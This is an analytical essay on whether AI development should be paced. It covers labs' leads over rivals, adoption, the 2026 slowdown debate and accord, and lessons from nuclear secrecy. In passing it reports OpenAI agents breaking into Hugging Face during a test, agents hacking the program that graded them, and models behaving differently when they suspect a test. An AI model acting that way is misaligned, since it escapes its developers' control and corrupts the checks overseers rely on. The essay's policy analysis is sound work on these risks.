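The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The one-year figure is a judgement. In this calculation, it implies that the homegrown share of China's speed, h, is between a third and two-thirds. If Interconnects is right about distillation, h could be closer to 1 and the catch-up time closer to the current lead of four to eight months.

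The calculation also overstates how long a leader would stay ahead if it stopped after releasing its best model. Followers could keep training on that model's answers until they caught up, and only then would they lose the help. A leader that kept the new model private would cut them off sooner, which favours holding systems back, as long as nobody steals the weights. But for a six-month lead to grow to ten years, h would have to be 0.05, meaning that the followers could do almost nothing by themselves, and GLM-5.3 alone makes that hard to believe.

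### How fast people and firms adopt AI

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. More than a billion people now use AI.

Price seems to affect which models firms adopt. The head of the software company Kong told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. Z.ai has reportedly reached $1 billion in annual revenue, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' own computers. Developers that catch up with the leaders therefore speed up adoption,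 because they compete on price.

AI can have many users before much depends on it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and they think each stage has speed limits. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

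Organisations adopt AI slowly for reasons that better models don't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of electricity, which didn't show up in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners had to change their buildings and ways of working before electric motors were much use. Organisations also have good reason to wait where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. If most of the economy moves like this, people will have time to notice problems and write rules, even if AI capabilities advance quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, and think drastic restrictions would do more harm than good.

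They restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. By then AI had proved decades-old conjectures, and the three call it transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. But they still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and on open-ended ones. That would help explain why many offices work much as they did before, even though a model can prove a famous theorem, since much office work has no answer to check. They also call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence.

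### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that grow with adoption. A hospital waits to adopt AI because it is responsible for its patients, but someone who wants to break into the hospital's computers doesn't need approval, and may find a tool good enough even if it fails nine times out of ten. Hacking also suits AI models because an attack either works or it doesn't, and a model can keep trying.

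When a developer fixes a flaw in open-source software, the repaired code often becomes public before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out from the repair what the flaw was. In an experiment Epoch AI published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox and produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Axios also mentions a real case in which attackers used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

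Slow adoption makes this problem worse. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the defence works only once millions of people have installed the fix. Resilience is a sensible answer to the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the same slow organisations they describe have to put it in place.

Developers can lose control of AI systems with even less adoption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone.

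The objection is weaker for biological weapons, because even a capable user still has to do the laboratory work, which novices in Hong and colleagues' trial found difficult with or without AI. A lone attacker may therefore face a delay between knowing how to do something and being able to do it, though a shorter one than a factory faces when it has to reorganise.

### How narrow tools spread

AlphaFold reached some three million researchers without a consumer product. Adoption was fast because researchers had to change so little about their work. A biologist could look up a structure in its free database in a minute and then carry on with the same experiment. AlphaFold has been slow to affect patients because clinical trials still take years, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

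AlphaFold is narrow, but others still came close to matching its second version in seven months and its third in about four, which is no slower than the catch-up between general models. Such a short lead hardly matters for a protein predictor, but with one of the 13 biological tools that RAND graded red, the developer's caution would protect people for only a few months, or not at all if the weights are already public.

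### Which process matters for which risk

Disruption depends mainly on adoption. If adoption takes decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, society has time to adjust anyway, and holding a model back for six months changes little. Delay matters much more if firms can hand over whole jobs to agents within a year or two, but a single company can't delay disruption much, because its customers can switch to a trailing competitor's cheaper model.

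For misuse, catch-up matters more, especially when an open-weight model acquires a dangerous ability, because nobody can withdraw the model after that. The four-to-seven-month lag UK AISI measured is in effect the time defenders have to prepare for each new hacking ability. After nearly five months, the open-source maintainers in Anthropic's project had fixed only a small fraction of their reported flaws.

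A loss of control can start inside the leading laboratory, before other laboratories begin to catch up or the public begins to adopt the technology. As others catch up, more laboratories could have the same accident, and the overall risk may depend most on the least careful of them. Adoption affects how much damage an agent could do, because people who rely on agents give them passwords, money and permission to act.

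## How rivals respond to a slowdown

A company that leads its rivals by six months could use part of that time to make its next system safer. But it would have to be able to afford the delay and believe that its rivals wouldn't use it to overtake them. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. The events of the next few months are the best evidence so far on whether rivals would take advantage of one company's slowdown.

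### Who pays for the frontier

General-purpose products bring in far more money than scientific AI does. Anthropic, which sells the general-purpose model Claude, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. AlphaFold's database is free, and Isomorphic Labs has no medicine to sell yet. Isomorphic's partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis, announced in January 2024, paid it $82.5 million up front, which Anthropic takes in every 11 hours or so at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Nearly $3 billion more was to follow if the work succeeded.

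Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing very fast, which would be hard if its competitors were selling newer models. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. A slowdown would therefore cost many people money, including people outside AI companies.

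Hassabis's order of development would have needed another source of money, because slow work on general AI would have been expensive and left little to sell for ten or twenty years. The narrow tools are cheaper, since they need far less computing power than general models, and Google could pay for AlphaFold from its other businesses and give the results away. Governments pay for CERN, Hassabis's model for the project, but its budget is only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, less than Anthropic takes in every two weeks.

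A joint project might have needed much less money than today's companies spend, because it would have had no customers to serve and no competitors to outrun. But the governments funding it would probably have wanted something in return, perhaps a military or economic advantage, and might still have wanted to develop the technology before another country did. Private funding doesn't make developers any more willing to wait. Google, supported by revenue from search, held its chatbot back until ChatGPT looked like a threat, then rushed out Bard.

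### Employees ask for a way to slow down

Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. The leading companies continued development, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The 2026 campaign for a slowdown came from inside the AI industry. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its own model training, according to Axios. So a company can stop by itself, at least briefly, when something goes badly wrong in its own systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then began telling White House officials that the whole industry might need to slow down.

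On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is the same incentive as in the race models. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. Willison gives a later total of 1,324 signatories.

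*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the petition, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen it, so the count does not measure opinion across the industry.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, but it committed nobody to anything. thezvi thinks the mild wording was a strength, because people could support preparing a brake without agreeing that it was time to use one. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the petition understated the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately. The mild wording probably attracted senior people, but it also let them sign and keep working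 at the same speed.

A few weeks later, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a stronger request. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they told the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They wanted the companies to cooperate until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition and said that companies must slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was his fear that within six to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

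By pacing, he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check, without stopping training altogether. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their staff.
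2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because it could break competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. An evaluator can see how fast a company is developing AI but can't make it slow down. The access still matters, because a company is more likely to keep to a limit on its pace if it can find out whether its rivals are exceeding theirs.

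Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Altman and Musk's support the same day. According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, Altman promised to give evaluators similar access, while Musk wrote "Dario is right" and promised nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI acted on the promise within about two months. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff from METR, the evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

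Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule holding every company to the same pace would benefit the leading company. That is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits. It doesn't make Amodei insincere, and Altman supported him even though OpenAI had fallen behind.

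### Washington's answer

The administration did not want to set them. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still chaired the president's science and technology council, told the companies to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that, because they were the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He rejected a waiver from competition law, which he said would let them "form a cartel", and any government approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, the risk of lawsuits and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

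Sacks was right that Anthropic could have slowed down that week, since a company that thinks its own work is reckless doesn't need permission to be more careful. But he was proposing that each company slow down alone, which the companies had called useless. An agreement to slow down together might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. In Gan's model of three laboratories, a slowdown by one reduced risk only about 27% as much as a slowdown by all three. Liability also offers little protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to sue.

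According to Grech, President Trump said pacing AI development would give China a competitive advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy".

Two weeks later, Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all of them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

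The accord created no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The text allows for laws later, but nobody has to wait for them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies had agreed to something like his first step, but the accord left out the speed limits in his second.

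On 3 December the White House said that the six companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. More than two months after the accord was signed, the companies had not yet shown how much the auditors would be allowed to see.

### The pace in autumn 2026

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research, a process Amodei had said companies should pursue "very carefully, if at all".

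Anthropic, the company that argued hardest for a slowdown, was still accelerating a month after its chief executive asked for one. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Its chief executive had not promised that Anthropic would reach any particular capability later than planned, and October was too soon to judge whether his essay would change anything.

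Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions mean that rivals who want to know whether Anthropic is slowing down have to trust METR's summary, which might not be enough to persuade them to give up billions of dollars.

OpenAI did not appear to be slowing down either. On the day of the accord, it announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent, including a new personal assistant. Basu notes that Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would have reduced some of the pressure from shareholders, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

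### The argument over China

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, Amodei thinks, a Chinese project will take the lead and run the risks of losing control of AI that American companies had been avoiding. Even if it avoids an accident, he thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

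The best evidence for this position is that Chinese companies have stayed close with far fewer chips. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute". In a paper on AI competition, Anthropic argues that democracies should protect their lead in computing power. The Decoder reports an estimate from the paper that Huawei's total computing capacity would be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories keep up through smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If Anthropic is right, better enforcement would lengthen the lead and give American companies more time to be careful.

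The calculation in the previous section gives a rough estimate of the time gained. Suppose the lead is six months and half of the Chinese companies' speed is homegrown. If the United States cut off all outside help while its own companies continued at full speed, the lead would grow by half a month every month and reach 12 months after a year. American companies could then stop completely for 24 months before losing their lead, rather than the 12 months they would have if they stopped at the outset. But they would have spent the first year racing, which Amodei wants them to do less of.

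The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should be willing to slow down first. If American companies release weaker models, their Chinese competitors have less to learn from, and if American companies invent fewer new methods, there is less to steal. The group therefore expects that if American development halted, China would take longer than its current lag to catch up. Racing might not preserve the lead, because China could steal a very capable model soon after an American company trained it. The lead could end up larger if companies used a pause to secure their systems. China might also slow down for its own safety. If it didn't, and was about to overtake the United States, the United States could speed up again.

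A plan to slow down and resume before China catches up answers the common objection that any slowdown lets China win the race, but it depends on someone noticing in time that the gap is closing. Public tests measure the gap only roughly, and nobody outside the companies knows how good their unreleased models are. A government that planned to wait until the last moment could easily resume too late.

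Bauschard questions what a "lead" means, because one country could have the best model while another uses AI in more factories and weapons, and a model can't build drones without minerals, engineers and assembly lines. He accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues. But he finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes that a Chinese AI would obediently serve the Chinese state. A very large American lead might also be dangerous, because Chinese leaders who expected to fall permanently behind could act against Taiwan or attack American AI projects before that happened.

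Amodei could reply that both dangers exist and that the Chinese state might control its systems long enough to use them. His assumption that American companies are the careful ones is harder to defend. The incident that prompted his essay happened at OpenAI, and he writes that similar, less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. In the earlier worked example, delay became harmful when the rival was much more dangerous than the developer that waited. If Chinese companies are only slightly more careless than American ones, American companies have more room to wait than he allows.

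Companies that want government contracts and light regulation also have good reason to promote the idea of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". China could still be a serious rival, even though companies benefit from saying so.

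The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Amodei would accept a slowdown of several months, and the AI Futures Project thinks slowing American companies alone could gain at most about a year. On either view, the United States could not wait ten years by itself. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. But during an agreement, countries could accumulate huge numbers of chips that they weren't using to build better AI. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all those chips at once and advance extremely quickly.

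The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. None of these promises concerns the speed of development or includes a way to verify compliance. An incident channel could still be useful, because an agreement to slow down would need officials who already know whom to contact.

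### What researchers and the public want

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of experts, covers 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% of those who answered it chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Respondents were asked to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of being overtaken doesn't explain why most didn't choose a slower rate. But the survey took place in 2023, before AI was doing much research, and opinions may have changed since.

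Americans in general are much keener on slowing down. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, about 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The Gallup question combines safety with data security, which many people would support for its own sake.

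Later that year the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of those surveyed, 64% thought nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or should ever build it. The institute also published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people had signed by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The signatures show that the idea has many committed supporters, but they don't measure what share of the public agrees.

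These questions were about the pace of AI development, and none offered a choice between narrow scientific tools and general-purpose systems. Someone who wants slower AI might still not want to lose a chatbot they use every day. The questions also didn't mention prices, pensions or China. Support could fall once a slowdown had visible downsides, as often happens with policies that are popular in principle.

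### What safety research needs

Even a slowdown that every rival joined would reduce risk only if people used the time well. Amodei thinks they couldn't have done so in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone very effectively. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

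For some kinds of research he is clearly right. Nobody could have used GPT-2 to study how 1,200 agents coordinate for days without permission. To find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, researchers need a model that can recognise one. Researchers can also use capable models to do some of the research. One commenter quoted by thezvi used to think a pause was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best safety researchers he knew.

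Other safety research did not have to wait, and Amodei did some of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he co-wrote in 2016, discussed how a system might get a high score without doing what its designers wanted. That year OpenAI showed a real case, in which a program that was supposed to win a boat race drove in circles collecting points. In 2017 he and other researchers trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare about 900 pairs of video clips. A version of this method later helped turn language models into usable chatbots. All these systems were much weaker than the models of 2023.

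On the other hand, ten years after the boat race, OpenAI's agents were trying to hack the program that graded them. Researchers had recognised the problem early and still hadn't solved it. This may be because they needed stronger models to make progress, or because companies put too little money into the problem while competing with each other.

Amodei's claim is weakest for work on institutions. Nobody needed a powerful model to give evaluators access, protect model weights from theft, settle what competition law allows or find ways to inspect a foreign data centre. In July 2026 the petition's signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools to slow AI down deliberately. Governments and companies could have started building those tools when people asked for a pause in 2023. The same is true of DNA screening and safeguards on biological tools.

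The fourth claim in Hassabis's proposal, that developers would use the extra time to make general AI safer, is plausible but depends on when they get that time. His joint project would have kept building general AI and studying each step, so its researchers would eventually have had capable models to examine. But if most of the extra decade had come before those models existed, it would have been more useful for preparation than for experiments. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay for the period after AI can fully automate programming, when going too fast is riskier and AI can help more with safety work. Its members' median forecasts for when AI will reach that point range from 2027 to 2030.

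The group also proposes a way to make companies use the time. A government could require them to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish most of the safety work, including the code, so any company that passed off capability research as safety research would be giving it to competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

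Another of its options would let companies use a model for their own AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. They could still sell newer models, so the public would probably get each model before the company used it to build the next one. This is nearly the reverse of keeping general AI in the laboratory until late. The delay would give outsiders time to find a model's faults before the company used it to design its successor.

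## The nuclear precedent

In the 1940s governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, which promised great benefits but could also destroy cities. Power stations and bombs relied on the same science, and rival countries wanted both. Scientists tried to keep their results from Nazi Germany, and the Second World War led governments to build bombs before power stations. Diplomats then tried to permit the safe activities while restricting the dangerous ones. Later, governments shared the peaceful technology with other countries and hoped that those countries would not build weapons.

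### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus, which releases energy. In December 1938 chemists in Germany discovered that neutrons, which are particles found in nuclei, could split uranium. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee from the Nazis, had been thinking about nuclear energy for years. He realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might run a power station or set off a bomb. Whether this would work depended on how many neutrons came out, and Szilard did not want Germany to know the number.

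Weart describes what happened next in *Scientists with a secret*. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was one of only two then working seriously on the question. His letter, which survives in their correspondence, was very tentative. He wrote that some physicists were discussing whether to stop publication, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, who ran the rival experiments at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about other matters and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

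Fermi had first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to hold back Columbia's papers after Szilard and another physicist, Edward Teller, outvoted him. Szilard's friends then cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Joliot thought it over and cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

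Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from a couple of refugees. He needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He had also seen American news reports suggesting that the secret was already out, although one had confused his result with a different, harmless one. On 19 April he told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory that could do the work.

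Three days later his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. But secrecy might have gained only a few months. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that after hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another.

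Secrecy worked better in 1940, when German troops were overrunning France. Fermi had found that graphite was good at slowing neutrons without absorbing them, as a reactor requires, and his university persuaded him not to publish. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The American physicist Gregory Breit got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones without government help. Weart thinks publishing the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement in a prominent American journal the same year and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

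### What the silence told the Soviet Union

Readers could see the effects of the censorship. Time reported that *The Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, looked through some recent foreign journals and found no articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia, a science news outlet, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging him to start building a bomb.

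The effect of Flerov's letter is unclear. According to Ord, the Soviets drew their inference from the missing names in 1940, so other people may have noticed before Flerov did. Soviet spies had also reported by early 1942 that Britain, the United States and Germany were all working on a bomb. Continued publication would not have kept the Soviet Union ignorant either. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already argued for military research on uranium, relying mostly on papers published abroad.

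The United States made a similar mistake in August 1945, when it published an official account of the bomb project to show scientists what they were now allowed to discuss. The first edition contained a sentence about a problem that could shut a reactor down, and officials removed it from the second. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned that the problem was important.

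AI companies face the same difficulty, as OpenAI's reported reaction to rumours about Anthropic's unreleased chatbot suggests. If a laboratory suddenly stops publishing on a subject, its competitors have good reason to look at that subject more closely. Keeping an AI method secret today is also much harder than what Szilard attempted. His first attempt failed even though he needed only a handful of laboratories to agree, and their leaders mostly knew each other and feared the same enemy.

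### Why weapons came before power

Joliot's view that power would come first was reasonable in 1939. Physicists then thought a bomb would need tons of uranium, and one of Joliot's associates estimated between 13 and 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a pound or two would be enough if the bomb were made of nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium.

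They underestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, though an aircraft could still carry it. The British committee that followed up their work estimated that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. A government that had known the real cost in 1941 might have hesitated.

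Most of the scientists joined the project because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. Frisch later explained why he hadn't dropped the idea: "We were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". The American government moved slowly at first, spending about $15 million in three years. After a visiting physicist from the British programme pressed the case, it spent about $1.8 billion in the next three. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

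By then Germany was hardly competing. It had lowered the priority of its programme in 1942, the year the American one expanded. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord still thinks the decision to race was reasonable given what people knew. German scientists understood by 1940 that plutonium, an element made in reactors, could be used in a bomb, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb.

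Ord also describes a case where ignorance of a rival made things more dangerous. In 1943 some of the leading American scientists feared that Germany had been running reactors for years and might poison Allied food with radioactive material. They began theoretical work on doing the same to Germany, and stopped only when further analysis suggested that such an attack was unlikely. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing more about rivals can increase the danger, but here the scientists assumed the worst because they knew almost nothing. But if Germany had known in 1942 how serious the American project was, it would probably have expanded its own.

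The first nuclear power station to supply an electricity grid opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in 1954, nine years after Hiroshima. Developing power stations before bombs would not necessarily have been safer, because a reactor fuelled with natural uranium turns some of that uranium into plutonium, and separating plutonium chemically is far easier than separating uranium-235. All five powers that worked on fission during the war began studying reactors for science or energy before they knew this. A peaceful programme would therefore have built much of what a plutonium bomb requires, though probably more slowly and without a war in which to use it. AlphaTensor raised a similar worry about general AI, on a much smaller scale.

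### How long the American lead lasted

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. From the dates Ord gives, the other countries followed after these intervals:

| Country | Years behind on the fission bomb | Years behind on the hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 | 1 to 3, depending on which test counts |
| United Kingdom | 7 | 5 |
| France | 15 | 16 |
| China | 19 | 15 |

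These leads were long compared with the four to eight months that now separate AI developers, but the first lead was much shorter than the American government expected. In September 1944, two of its senior science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Military planners instead assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and the Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most of them.

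Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme one or two years. By 1944 the head of the programme had a batch of about 3,000 pages of stolen material to review. After Hiroshima, every government also knew that a bomb was possible, so none had to worry about spending a fortune on something that might not work.

Despite tight security at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb, important ideas leaked to Soviet spies within about two months to two years. Ord therefore thinks that a developer can't count on building powerful AI first and using its lead to work on safety afterwards, so researchers have to do the safety work at the same time. This counts against Bostrom's plan to develop the capability quickly and then pause, unless the pause is short or the rivals pause too. But the Soviet Union had unusually good spies, many of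 whom helped it out of political conviction, and a company's rivals may not find such willing helpers.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal line

In early 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, led in practice by Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. Their proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, is the closest historical parallel to allowing narrow AI while restricting general AI. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers its history in detail.

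The consultants did not think that inspections alone would work. If countries may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant still has to guess what its owners intend to do with it. They proposed instead to divide nuclear activities into two groups:

| "Dangerous", for an international authority only | "Safe", for individual countries under licence |
|---|---|
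| Mining and refining uranium | Research with small amounts of material |
| Producing uranium-235 and plutonium | Power stations running on treated fuel |
| Research on weapons | Other peaceful uses of that fuel |

Under this division, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would have much less to argue about. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the report, the authority would do its own weapons research so that it knew enough to recognise new threats. It would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

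The division depended on a technical idea called denaturing. Before giving fuel to a country, the authority would mix in another form of the same element that spoiled the fuel for bombs but not for power stations. The two forms would be chemically identical, so nobody could separate them by ordinary chemistry.

Denaturing was a much weaker safeguard than it sounded. Anyone who could enrich uranium could reverse it. The report acknowledged this but said the work would need large installations and considerable skill. For plutonium, the obvious additive was plutonium-240, which makes a simple bomb go off too early and fizzle. But scientists at Los Alamos had already faced this problem, because their plutonium contained some plutonium-240, and had solved it with a faster design that crushes the plutonium inwards. Other scientists criticised denaturing soon after the report became public, and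 Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the planners could plausibly have foreseen its failure.

The report called for "constant reconsideration of the dividing line" between safe and dangerous activities. This was good advice but hard to write into a treaty, because every revision would take something away from a country that had planned its power stations around the old line.

Leaving hazardous data out of a biological model's training is similar to denaturing nuclear fuel. However, one research group with modest computing power may be able to undo it, whereas removing a denaturant from nuclear fuel would have taken a factory. Aguirre's three-part criterion has a similar weakness, because someone can add autonomy to a permitted system with ordinary software. Such restrictions can still be useful if getting around them takes time and other people can see it happening. The consultants expected that a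 country that seized the authority's plants would need a while to make bombs, and that other countries would use the time to respond.

### How Baruch changed the plan

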